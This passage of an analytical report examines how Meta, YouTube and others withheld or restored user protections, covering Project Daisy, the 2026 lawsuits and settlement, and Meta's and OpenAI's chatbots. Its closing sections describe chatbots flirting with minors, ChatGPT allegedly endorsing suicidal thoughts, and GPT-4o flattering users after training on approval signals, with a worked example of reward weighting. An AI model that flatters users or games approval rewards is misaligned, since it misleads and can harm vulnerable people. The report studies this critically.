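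Hegeman's email shows that executives feared losing users to competitors, but not that the fear was justified. He wrote about Asian markets without naming a company, and the quoted passages include no estimate of how many people would leave Instagram over the filters. The case also fails the third part of the test, because the studies and expert advice came before the ban ended and nobody has published a comparison of users' body image before and after.

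### Project Daisy

Instagram's researchers also considered like counts one of the main reasons people compared themselves with others on the app, and they linked such comparisons to loneliness, low mood and poor body image. According to one internal document, 68% of teenage girls experienced negative social comparison on Instagram. In 2019, Mosseri announced that Instagram would test hiding like counts, a project code-named Daisy.

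According to the school districts' brief, both teenagers and adults in the tests compared their likes with other people's less often when the counts were hidden. One employee called Daisy a rare change that could improve well-being for almost everyone, and researchers concluded that people would be "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves". But "significantly" probably means only that the effect was unlikely to be due to chance, and the quoted passages don't give its size. Comparing likes less often also doesn't necessarily mean better mental health. According to another internal message, Instagram would need stronger evidence than it had shown Zuckerberg in a review that February.

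The figures for the cost were more precise. Daisy reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. The earlier estimates of what a protection costs assumed that revenue falls in proportion to time spent, but Daisy's revenue loss was more than three times what that assumption would predict. At Meta's 2024 level of advertising revenue, a 1% fall would be worth $1.6 billion a year, compared with about $470 million for a 0.29% fall. If the 1% referred only to Instagram's revenue, both amounts would be smaller, but the ratio between them would be the same.

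Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes, because people seemed to be interacting and not playing a game. But he was unconvinced that hiding them for everyone would be good. After the tests in early 2020, Meta shelved the project. Meta brought it back in 2021 as an option in the settings menu, and 0.72% of users turned it on, fewer than the company had expected.

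Some staff who worked on well-being concluded that they could not succeed. One wrote that they doubted any broad change to improve well-being could launch if Daisy, with so much research behind it, could not. A message from the growth side read, "It's a social comparison app, fucking get used to it." Meta's August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general would hide like counts from teenagers by default. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it.

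Daisy passes the first part of the attribution test because Meta withheld a default that its researchers recommended. It comes closer to passing the third part than the other cases do, because Meta tested the protection on users and recorded what changed. But the tests measured the benefit of hiding likes, and nobody measured what happened to people whose like counts stayed visible after Meta shelved the project.

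The reasons quoted in the brief are revenue and time spent, with no mention of a rival. Meta shelved Daisy, decided against making accounts private by default and lifted the filter ban in the first half of 2020, when it was already losing users' time to TikTok. That pressure may have influenced all three decisions, but only the filter documents mention competition. In the other two cases, the expected loss of users or revenue was enough of an argument on its own.

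## What brought protections back

In 2020, Meta shelved its plan to hide like counts, although its tests suggested that hiding them would help people. A federal court judgment entered in August 2026 gives Meta until late February 2027 to hide them from teenagers by default. Other protections came back sooner, under other kinds of pressure. The table gives one example of each kind, with the delay counted from the earliest recorded proposal or finding inside the company.

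| Pressure | Inside the company | Protection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | By 2016, Zunger proposes that YouTube stop recommending videos that nearly break its rules | YouTube stops recommending some extremist videos, June 2017 | At least 6 months |
| Public criticism | The same proposal | YouTube recommends fewer borderline videos of all kinds, January 2019 | At least 2 years |
| Regulators | A Meta researcher recommends private accounts for teenagers, autumn 2019 | Instagram makes private the default for new users under 16, July 2021 | Just under 2 years |
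| Courts | Tests find that people compare themselves less when like counts are hidden, early 2020 | Meta must hide the counts from teenagers by default, February 2027 | About 7 years |

The true delays may be longer, since staff may have raised the same problems earlier without leaving a record. The pressures also overlapped, so the first column gives one likely cause among others.

### Advertisers

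In February 2017, The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on extremist YouTube videos and helping to fund the people who posted them. The British government suspended its YouTube advertising in March, and AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson soon did the same. Analysts at the bank Nomura estimated that YouTube could lose $750 million that year, or about 7.5% of its revenue.

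Google apologised and gave advertisers more control over where their ads appeared. In April, YouTube stopped running ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. These measures protected the brands, but viewers could still come across the same extremist videos without ads. In June, YouTube did more for viewers by putting a warning in front of videos that contained inflammatory religious or supremacist messages but broke no rule, and it stopped recommending them. Terrorists had just attacked Manchester and London, and politicians were blaming internet companies, which gave YouTube another reason to act.

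Facebook had less to lose from its own boycott. In June 2020, civil rights groups including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP asked companies to stop buying Facebook ads in July to protest hate speech on the platform. More than 1,000 companies joined. Facebook's shares fell by over 8% on the day that Unilever, one of the world's largest advertisers, announced it was pulling its ads. But Facebook had millions of advertisers, and the top 100 brought in only about 6% of its advertising revenue. If all 100 had stayed away all month, Facebook would have lost roughly 0.5% of a year's advertising revenue. In the quarter that began with the boycott, its advertising revenue was 22% higher than a year earlier.

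Facebook made modest concessions. It said it would label rule-breaking posts that it left up as newsworthy, and it banned ads describing people of a particular race, religion or immigration status as a threat. In October it banned Holocaust denial, which the organisers had long wanted, though Zuckerberg said evidence of rising antisemitic violence had changed his mind. None of these measures changed the points system that rewarded arguments.

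Advertisers had more leverage over YouTube and won more changes from it. But even a very large loss of revenue doesn't guarantee that a platform will restore protections. X lost about half its advertising revenue after Musk cut its moderation staff, and in 2024 it sued a group of advertisers, accusing them of an illegal boycott. The revenue from advertisers who would otherwise leave (A in the earlier cost model) protects users only if the owner cares about the money, and only from harms that embarrass a brand. It doesn't protect teenagers from unwanted messages, for example, because no ads appear next to them.

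### YouTube's change of 2019

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were videos promoting a fake cure for a serious illness, claiming that the Earth is flat or making false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. YouTube estimated that the change would affect less than 1% of its videos. The affected videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them by searching or subscribing to the channel.

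This happened without a new law requiring it, after journalists and academics had spent a year repeatedly publishing examples of recommendations leading from ordinary videos to conspiracy theories. One of the most persistent critics, Guillaume Chaslot, had worked on YouTube's recommendations as an engineer.

YouTube said in December 2019 that the time Americans spent watching this material through recommendations, on channels they did not subscribe to, had fallen by 70%. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) independently checked for a decline in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*. They collected about eight million recommendations over 15 months, starting from more than a thousand news and information channels, and trained a classifier to recognise conspiracy videos. Recommendations of these videos fell steeply until the spring of 2019 and then partly recovered.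 By the end of the study, they were about 40% less common than when YouTube announced the change.

Both figures can be right. YouTube measured viewing time, while the outside team counted recommendations, and conspiracy theories are only part of what YouTube considers borderline. The researchers also collected recommendations without logging in, so they could not see what YouTube showed to people who had long watched such videos. Chaslot had an interest in finding that little had changed, which makes a finding of substantial improvement more believable. The partial recovery is a reason to keep checking after the announcement.

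YouTube made this change while it had strong competition. Meta was already blaming TikTok for some of Instagram's lost time that year, and YouTube worried in a 2019 strategy document that Meta's revenue was growing faster than its own. In a simple race to the bottom, YouTube would have kept any video that held people's attention. But it may have lost very little by adding the protection. A person who doesn't get a flat-Earth video next will usually get something else, so a 70% fall in viewing of one small category could leave total viewing almost unchanged. YouTube's example shows that a company can tighten its feed under competition, at least when it isn't losing badly and gives up little by doing so.

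### Regulators in Britain, Europe and Australia

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code (the Children's Code) directs online services to put children's interests first and give them high privacy settings by default. The data protection regulator began enforcing it on 2 September 2021. About five weeks earlier, Instagram made accounts private by default for new users under 16, and YouTube and TikTok also announced changes that summer. The companies introduced many of these settings well beyond Britain, presumably because one product for every country is easier to run.

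The timing is good evidence that regulation mattered, but it doesn't show that this particular code was decisive. One Meta employee thought the aim was to win regulators over to the company's planned Instagram for children. Britain has since gone further with the Online Safety Act, which from July 2025 has required services to protect children from harmful material, including in their feeds, and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

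The European Union's Digital Services Act has produced one quick result and several slow ones. In April 2024, the European Commission opened a case against TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave adults in France and Spain points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching and liking videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days and promised in August not to bring them back in the EU. The case took 105 days. But the rewards were new and available in only two EU countries, so TikTok gave up little.

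The Commission has taken much longer to deal with Meta's main products. It opened a case about children on Facebook and Instagram in May 2024. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) records two sets of preliminary findings since then. In April 2026, the Commission found that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off the two services. In July, it objected to their addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender systems. Meta can contest preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision, and neither set had led to one by the end of August. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

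Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the largest platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Meta said in August 2026 that it had removed access to 756,000 Australian accounts. This shows that the law changed what Meta does, but not how many of those teenagers opened another account with a false age or moved to an app the law doesn't cover.

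The Australian fine is less than two hours of Meta's revenue, so its size alone can't explain why Meta acted. Outsiders can easily check whether a 14-year-old has an account, and the same law covers TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, so obeying it doesn't send Meta's teenage users to those rivals. A small fine may work less well when a breach is hard to see. Jurors in Oakland saw a document about Meta's responses to regulation which read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." According to the document, the company also sometimes complied in the most minimal way possible. Instagram's design director, Francesco Fogu, could not remember whether he had written this, according to Ortutay.

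### What the American courts decided in 2026

Four cases went to trial in the United States in 2026. Several relied on the same internal documents, but their claims and outcomes differed.

| Trial | Main claim | Decision | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | The design of Instagram and YouTube harmed one young user | A jury found Meta and Google negligent, 25 March | $6 million |
| New Mexico, first stage | Meta misled the public | A jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law, 24 March | $375 million |
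| New Mexico, second stage | Meta's platforms were a public nuisance | A judge ordered payments and safety measures, 6 August | $567 million |
| Tennessee | Similar claims about Instagram | Settled during the trial, 26 August | Part of the national settlement |
| Oakland | Meta designed addictive products, misled consumers and collected children's data | Settled during the trial, 26 August | $12.2 billion to $17.2 billion |

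The plaintiff in Los Angeles was a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury found both companies negligent in designing their platforms. The verdict concerned only her injuries, so jurors did not have to decide whether social media harms teenagers in general. The award is tiny for companies of this size, but other people have similar claims pending.

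New Mexico's case against Meta began with an investigation in which the attorney general's office set up a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl, which the office said quickly attracted sexual solicitations. In March, the jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the harm its apps caused to mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The penalty works out to $5,000 per violation.

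Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second stage, finding that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among young people in New Mexico, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, of which $420 million is for treatment and most of the rest is for prevention and screening. He also limited under-18 accounts to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and ordered Meta to improve how it detects users' ages. Meta must try to build a better model for finding children under 13 within two years, and must give schools a way to report suspected accounts. The measures will apply for five years, according to Sinkewicz's *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

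New Mexico had also asked for changes to Meta's recommender systems, but Biedscheid refused to order them. He thought that doing so might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. But in April, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not bar that state's claims about Meta's design. On 5 August, the day before Biedscheid's order, a federal judge considering a California law ruled that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. American courts have therefore not settled whether they can order a company to change its ranking, and many of the protections in the earlier cases were part of ranking.

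The Oakland case was by far the largest. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in October 2023, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first. They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young people and had misled the public about the danger. All 29 states also accused Meta of illegally collecting data from children under 13. Meta denied trying to addict children and said its research showed no clear link between teenagers' use of social media and poor well-being, The Jerusalem Post reported.

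Meta appealed on Section 230 grounds to stop the trial. A federal appeals court dismissed the appeal and refused to delay the case, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The trial opened on 18 August with an advisory jury, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers was to make the decision. Eight days later, before Zuckerberg had testified, the states announced a settlement. Tennessee, then in the middle of its own trial in Nashville, joined the settlement.

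Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day, but neither she nor the jury ruled on the states' allegations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The internal documents and testimony from Oakland are still valuable evidence, but the settlement is not a finding that Meta set out to addict children. It also does not resolve the lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

### How large the settlement is

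The states and Meta have published different totals. PPC Land added up the payment schedules and found a minimum of $12.2 billion and a maximum of $17.2 billion, most of it spread over ten years. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, noted that the settlement is a fraction of Meta's revenue. The maximum is about a month's revenue. The states had indicated that they might seek nearly $200 billion in penalties. Meta had warned in a court filing of up to $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely or impossible.

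The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.2 billion a year and cover a long list of alleged wrongs. Hiding like counts might have cost Meta as much as $1.6 billion a year in advertising revenue. Even if Meta's leaders in 2020 had foreseen the settlement, they could have concluded that shelving the project was still profitable.

The new product rules may therefore matter more than the money. Under the settlement, described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day by default and block the apps between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also silence most notifications during school hours and overnight, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful material within six hours. It can no longer offer them filters that imitate cosmetic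 surgery, which Zuckerberg decided to allow in 2020.

By late December 2026, Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. Take a Break, a similar reminder, was optional, and fewer than 2% of teenagers switched it on. Teenagers will get the new interruptions without having to look for a setting.

The two-hour limit has large exceptions. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it. After two hours on Reels, a teenager can keep watching long videos, and Meta can keep earning money from them. PPC Land points out that this gives the company an incentive to move teenagers towards longer videos. The rule bars Meta from suggesting them as an alternative when the limit takes effect, but not from promoting them earlier in the day.

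Teenagers will also be able to choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, but Instagram's optional protections have a very poor record. The settlement tries to address this by requiring Meta to offer the choice within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, with no answer preselected. Far more teenagers should consider the option than if it were only in a menu, but they may still prefer the ranked feed.

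In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Katharina Kopp objected that Meta will still make nearly all its money by selling young people's attention to advertisers. She is right about the incentive. In the cost model, the settlement raises the penalty for dropping a protection but doesn't change how much user time Meta loses by keeping it, so Meta will have the same reason as before to look for gaps in the rules.

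### A test of 47 safety features

A company can restore a protection on paper and still leave users exposed. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, published in September 2025, tested the features that Instagram had announced for teenagers. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, carried out the tests with the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy and several child safety organisations. They created accounts that posed as teenagers and adults, then checked whether each feature still existed and whether a curious teenager or an ill-intentioned adult could easily get round it.

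| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or substantially ineffective | 30 | 64% |
| Reduced harm, but with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as described | 8 | 17% |

Some failures were basic. Instagram blocked searches for certain eating-disorder terms, but users could get round the block with a small change in spelling. Features that worked included a setting that silences notifications at night and the requirement that a parent approve changes to a younger teenager's settings. Reuters repeated some of the tests and got similar results.

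Meta replied that the study misrepresented its tools and how parents and teenagers use them. It also credited Teen Accounts with improvements such as less unwanted contact. Both sides could be right, because a filter that a determined tester can defeat may still prevent a lot of accidental exposure. A test with a handful of accounts also can't measure how often ordinary teenagers come to harm.

Counting features also gives each one the same weight. A working private account may protect a teenager more than ten comment tools that fail, so "64% failed" doesn't mean that 64% of the protection was lost. Béjar is also a longstanding critic who later testified against Meta in Oakland. But his team described its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, while Meta gave no figures to support its claim about reduced harm. Only Meta could have run a holdout experiment, which would have settled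 more of the argument.

The settlement should produce better evidence. Meta must pay for an independent auditor who can examine internal data, including data on how the pauses affect the heaviest teenage users. The auditor will publish a summary of each final report, though the first is not due until after August 2027. Meta may no longer mislead people about how well its safety features work, but the auditor will not check its statements on this important subject. Enforcement depends on a majority of a committee of six attorneys general.

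All the teenage defaults also depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Meta had earlier estimated internally that 30–40% of teenagers on Instagram had registered as adults. Starting in August 2027, the settlement limits the share of teenagers Meta may wrongly classify as adults. If Meta uses an age-checking method bought from another company, the limit is 3% for those aged 13 to 15 and 10% for those aged 16 and 17. If Meta uses its own method, the limits start at 7% and 14%.

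Suppose 1,000 users are aged 13 to 15 and 350 of them have registered as adults. If Meta relied on stated ages, the new defaults would miss all 350. At the limits in the settlement, they would miss 30 or 70. That improvement could protect more teenagers than any single new feature. Unlike most of Meta's earlier promises, this one has numerical limits, and an outsider has to test every year whether Meta meets them.

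### Rules that bind every rival

A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. When Meta's expert witness paid people to use Facebook less, they moved a disproportionate share of that time to TikTok and YouTube. A daily limit on one company's apps might therefore hurt that company's business more than it reduces teenagers' time online. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said after the settlement that "this framework will only work if all our peers join us".

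The argument is sound, even though Meta would benefit commercially from restrictions on its competitors. The earlier payoff table showed that if only one firm faces a penalty, the other can drop the protection and take the first firm's users. The settlement deals with this by making Meta's obligations depend on what Snap, TikTok and YouTube do.

| | If the three rivals don't join | If all three are bound by similar rules |
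|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Meta's apps | 1 hour per app, 2 hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| How long the time limits last | 5 years | Until August 2036 |
| Further payments by Meta | None | Up to $5 billion, if the richest rivals also pay |

The rivals can join by signing an agreement with the states, becoming subject to a law with similar requirements, or adopting the limits voluntarily and submitting to an outside audit. If even one rival doesn't join, the stricter terms don't apply. The states have $5 billion at stake, so they have good reason to pursue the other companies.

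The dependence also works in the other direction. If a state later gives Snap, TikTok or YouTube easier terms on age checks, time limits or auditing, it must ease Meta's terms to match. Meta could then weaken a court-ordered protection because of a deal it had no part in. Meta might never have agreed to the rules without a clause like this, but the clause could make the least demanding settlement the standard for everyone.

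Companies can undo their own promises more easily than binding rules. Meta ended fact-checking in the United States with an announcement, and it removed fourteen demotion guidelines from its published list, mostly without giving a reason. To drop the two-hour limit before it expires, Meta would have to publicly persuade a court or the states. YouTube has shown that a voluntary protection can also have a real effect, so the advantage of a binding rule is mainly that it is harder to withdraw.

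There is little evidence yet on how long common rules last. Australia's age limit dates only from December 2025, and most of the American settlement has yet to take effect. Governments can also change their minds. In 2019, TikTok accepted a federal court order over its collection of children's data. On 22 August 2026, four days before Meta's settlement, the Justice Department moved to cancel that order after TikTok paid $400 million.

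## Competition and the safety of consumer chatbots

While Meta was defending its feeds in court, it was promoting AI chatbots that people can talk to as companions. A chatbot writes its own replies instead of choosing among other people's posts, so it needs different protections from a feed. Most of these protections are limits on what it may write, settings that control who can use it, and tests that a new version must pass before release. A company in a hurry can weaken any of them, and both Meta and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have been accused of doing so.

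### Meta's AI companions

Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's Digital Companions Will Talk Sex With Users*, described Meta's rush to make its chatbot companions popular on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Staff in several departments worried that the rush had crossed ethical lines, partly because Meta had quietly made the bots capable of sexual role-play. According to TechSpot's summary of the article, Zuckerberg told employees, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." He asked why the bots couldn't use people's profile data, message them first or start video calls. He initially resisted a staff proposal to limit the companions to older teenagers.

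In the remark, Zuckerberg names two rivals but doesn't say that either was beating Meta at companion chatbots. He seems to have been thinking of earlier products that Meta had been slow to match. Meta created Reels in response to a rival that had already taken users' time, but with chatbots the memory of such a loss may have been enough to make it loosen protections. If so, a company can start loosening its protections before any competitor has gained on it. But TechSpot quotes the remark alongside Zuckerberg's requests for new features, so he may not have been explaining his resistance to an age limit.

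Restricting romance would also have made the bots much less appealing. People familiar with the work said that users mainly turned to the bots for companionship, often with romantic undertones. In the earlier cost model, such a large loss of appeal might make even a company with no close rival hesitate to ban romantic chat.

Documents from New Mexico's case against Meta show that safety staff objected early. According to Finviz, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that they did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic characters under 18 for adults. Meta launched its AI companions early that year. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, quoted a Reuters report on messages between two employees in March 2024. One had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". The messages also mentioned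 work on romantic chatbots for users under 18.

These are employees' accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted. A manager who tells a colleague that the chief executive has already decided may be reporting a decision or just trying to end an argument.

In August 2025, Reuters obtained an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which permitted the company's chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. It also let them generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Global News, which carried the story, reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them.

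Meta called the passage an error, according to a letter from the US senator Ed Markey (2025). Several departments had reviewed the document, though mistakes do get through long ones. A company may only have to change a number to weaken a demotion, but somebody at Meta had to write in plain English that a chatbot could flirt with a child, and others had to approve it.

Horwitz reported all three sets of disclosures. He told the podcast host Justin Hendrix that he had moved from The Wall Street Journal to Reuters in mid-2025. But the evidence relies on his judgement to different degrees. Meta authenticated the guidelines, and New Mexico obtained the messages through legal discovery. The remark about Snapchat and TikTok, the only part that names a rival, has the weakest support because it became public through unnamed sources.

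### What Meta changed

After sustained lobbying by staff, Meta introduced its first restriction, which barred accounts registered to teenagers from using bots that other users had created. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed available from the age of 13, and adults could still talk to sexualised characters that posed as schoolgirls.

Outside pressure then grew. In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into how Meta and six other companies protect children who use chatbots as companions, and Markey asked Meta to stop giving minors access to its chatbots until it could show the chatbots were safe. In October, Meta announced parental controls and said its AI chats with teenagers would follow the PG-13 standard, borrowed from American film ratings, that it was introducing for their Instagram accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that child safety groups were sceptical. In January 2026, Meta paused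 teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether, according to Fortune (2026).

Meta announced the parental controls about 19 months after an employee described Zuckerberg's refusal in messages. That is close to the delay for private accounts on Instagram and much shorter than the delay for hiding like counts.

The case passes the first part of the attribution test because Meta withheld parental controls and permitted conversations that its safety staff thought indefensible. It only partly passes the second, because the reported remark mentions rivals but no particular safeguard. It fails the third because nobody has published a measurement of harm before and after these decisions. Fortune cited a Common Sense Media survey in which more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions and half used them regularly, but the survey covers every company's products and measures use rather than harm.

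### The claim that OpenAI was racing Google

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. People suing OpenAI allege that it cut safety testing so that it could bring the launch forward and get ahead of Google. Particle.news' *Families Sue OpenAI in California, Alleging ChatGPT Role in Four Suicides* describes lawsuits from November 2025 whose plaintiffs claim that OpenAI reduced months of testing to about a week. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that helps bring such cases, accuses OpenAI of releasing powerful products to the public and learning from what happens.

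If the plaintiffs can prove this, the case will pass the first two parts of the attribution test. Among the feed cases, only Instagram's cosmetic surgery filters have comparably direct evidence of competition, and that evidence is an email from the time of the decision. The claim about Google is still an allegation by people seeking damages.

The pressure would also have been unusual. Launching the day before Google's conference could have been worth something to OpenAI even if it wasn't losing users to Google, because Google's announcements might have drawn attention away from OpenAI's. A week's delay might have done little lasting damage to OpenAI's business, but its managers would have had to decide within days whether to accept it.

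The short testing is harder to connect to later harm. In the year after the launch, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each with further training, so people who talked to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 were using a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in May 2024. Longer testing might not have caught the relevant problems either, because OpenAI's release process still had no specific test for flattery a year after the launch. The missing test is a fault in OpenAI's testing in general, but it weakens the argument that hurrying to beat Google caused the later harm.

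### The lawsuits and OpenAI's replies

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Four families sue over the deaths of people aged 17 to 48 |
| December 2025 | The estate of an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her sues OpenAI and its partner Microsoft |
| February 2026 | A California court coordinates 12 cases |
| April 2026 | A federal judge refuses to pause a case over two deaths |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
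| July 2026 | Plaintiffs' lawyers expect about two dozen suits to become 50 or more |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue, and private plaintiffs file five new suits |

The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In the December case, the woman's estate claims that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) expected the litigation to last for years. Families were still taking their cases to a San Francisco court on 1 December 2026 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

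OpenAI has denied responsibility in two lawsuits over ChatGPT. When a California teenager died by suicide and his family sued, the company replied that his misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

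Causation will be very hard for the plaintiffs to prove. Someone may talk to a chatbot because they are already in a mental health crisis, and a transcript records what the chatbot wrote, not what would have happened without it. One father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions. That is evidence that the conversations dwelt on a theme, but it can't establish how much they contributed to the boy's death.

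The misuse defence also has a weakness. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus. For deaths before that date, OpenAI can argue that it hadn't anticipated this use, but that would be much harder to argue about later deaths.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states' claims resemble those in the cases against Meta. The states accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, including through age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also accuse it of hurrying from one model to the next without enough testing. In Bernard and Hendrix's summary, the states do not attribute this hurry to a particular competitor. A federal judge sent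 Florida's case back to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Nine state courts may therefore consider many of the same claims, and they may disagree.

### An update that flattered users

The states also cite sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as evidence that OpenAI tried to make people dependent on ChatGPT. The best-known example began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

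OpenAI trained the model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the company rates them using a set of reward signals, which may measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether users like it. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that were rated highly. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

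OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery before it released the update. The results of its standard evaluations looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users, although staff also tested how the model answered questions about subjects such as suicide. Some expert testers thought the update "felt" slightly off, but flattery was not on their list of things to check. OpenAI then gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it.

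The testers were uneasy about the model, but users approved of it, and managers decided to launch. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The user test was especially unlikely to catch the problem, because it counted the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will score better on a test that measures approval.

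By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the user tests looked good.

OpenAI did not remove any safety rule, and its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy throughout. The update still passes the first part of the attribution test, because OpenAI's changes weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. It fails the second part because OpenAI's account mentions no rival and no other evidence connects the update to one, though OpenAI might not have volunteered a rival's influence. On the third part, OpenAI described the flattery as noticeable but published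 no figures for how much it increased or how many people it harmed.

### How training on approval resembles ranking by engagement

A simple version of the training reward looks much like the formula that Facebook uses to rank a feed:

reward = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + vₙrₙ

Each r is an answer's rating on one signal, and each v is the weight the company gives that signal. OpenAI has not published its weights. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with an obvious flaw, and the main signal has a weight of 1. These ratings are invented.

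| | Points out the flaw | Praises the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| User approval | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| **Reward with approval weighted at 0** | **0.80** | **0.50** |
| **Reward with approval weighted at 0.4** | **0.96** | **0.86** |
| **Reward with approval weighted at 0.8** | **1.12** | **1.22** |

Once the weight on approval exceeds 0.6, training favours praise, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin as before. Similarly, the platform in the earlier example was still demoting the abusive rant when it returned to the top of the feed.

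Companies rely on such signals for similar reasons. A thumbs-up is immediate and easy to collect, whereas bad advice may take months to do damage, and the company may never hear about it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

However, even an angry comment helps a post spread on Facebook, while a thumbs-down usually shows OpenAI that an answer was bad. Approval is therefore a better guide than engagement to what people want, but it is a poor guide when they want to hear something untrue. As a result, it tends to encourage flattery rather than the arguments that engagement encourages.

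A ranking system is also limited to what people have posted. Political parties in Poland had to learn that attacks did well and then write more of them. In reinforcement learning, the model itself adapts, because each round of training moves it towards whatever scored well in the last one. It can develop a way of pleasing people that nobody planned, even before the public has used the new version.

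Training affects everybody who uses the model, whereas a feed mostly responds to each person separately. If millions of people reward flattery, the next version may also flatter someone who has never rated an answer and would prefer criticism. Chatbots can also personalise their answers by remembering earlier conversations. OpenAI found that this memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

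Feeds and chatbots also differ in how a company can undo a mistake. Facebook could cut the weight on angry reactions and immediately reorder the same posts. OpenAI can't remove a signal's influence from a finished model by changing the training formula, because the model has already learned from that signal. OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because it had kept the earlier version. If the fault had developed gradually over several updates, there would have been no obvious version to go back to.

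### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

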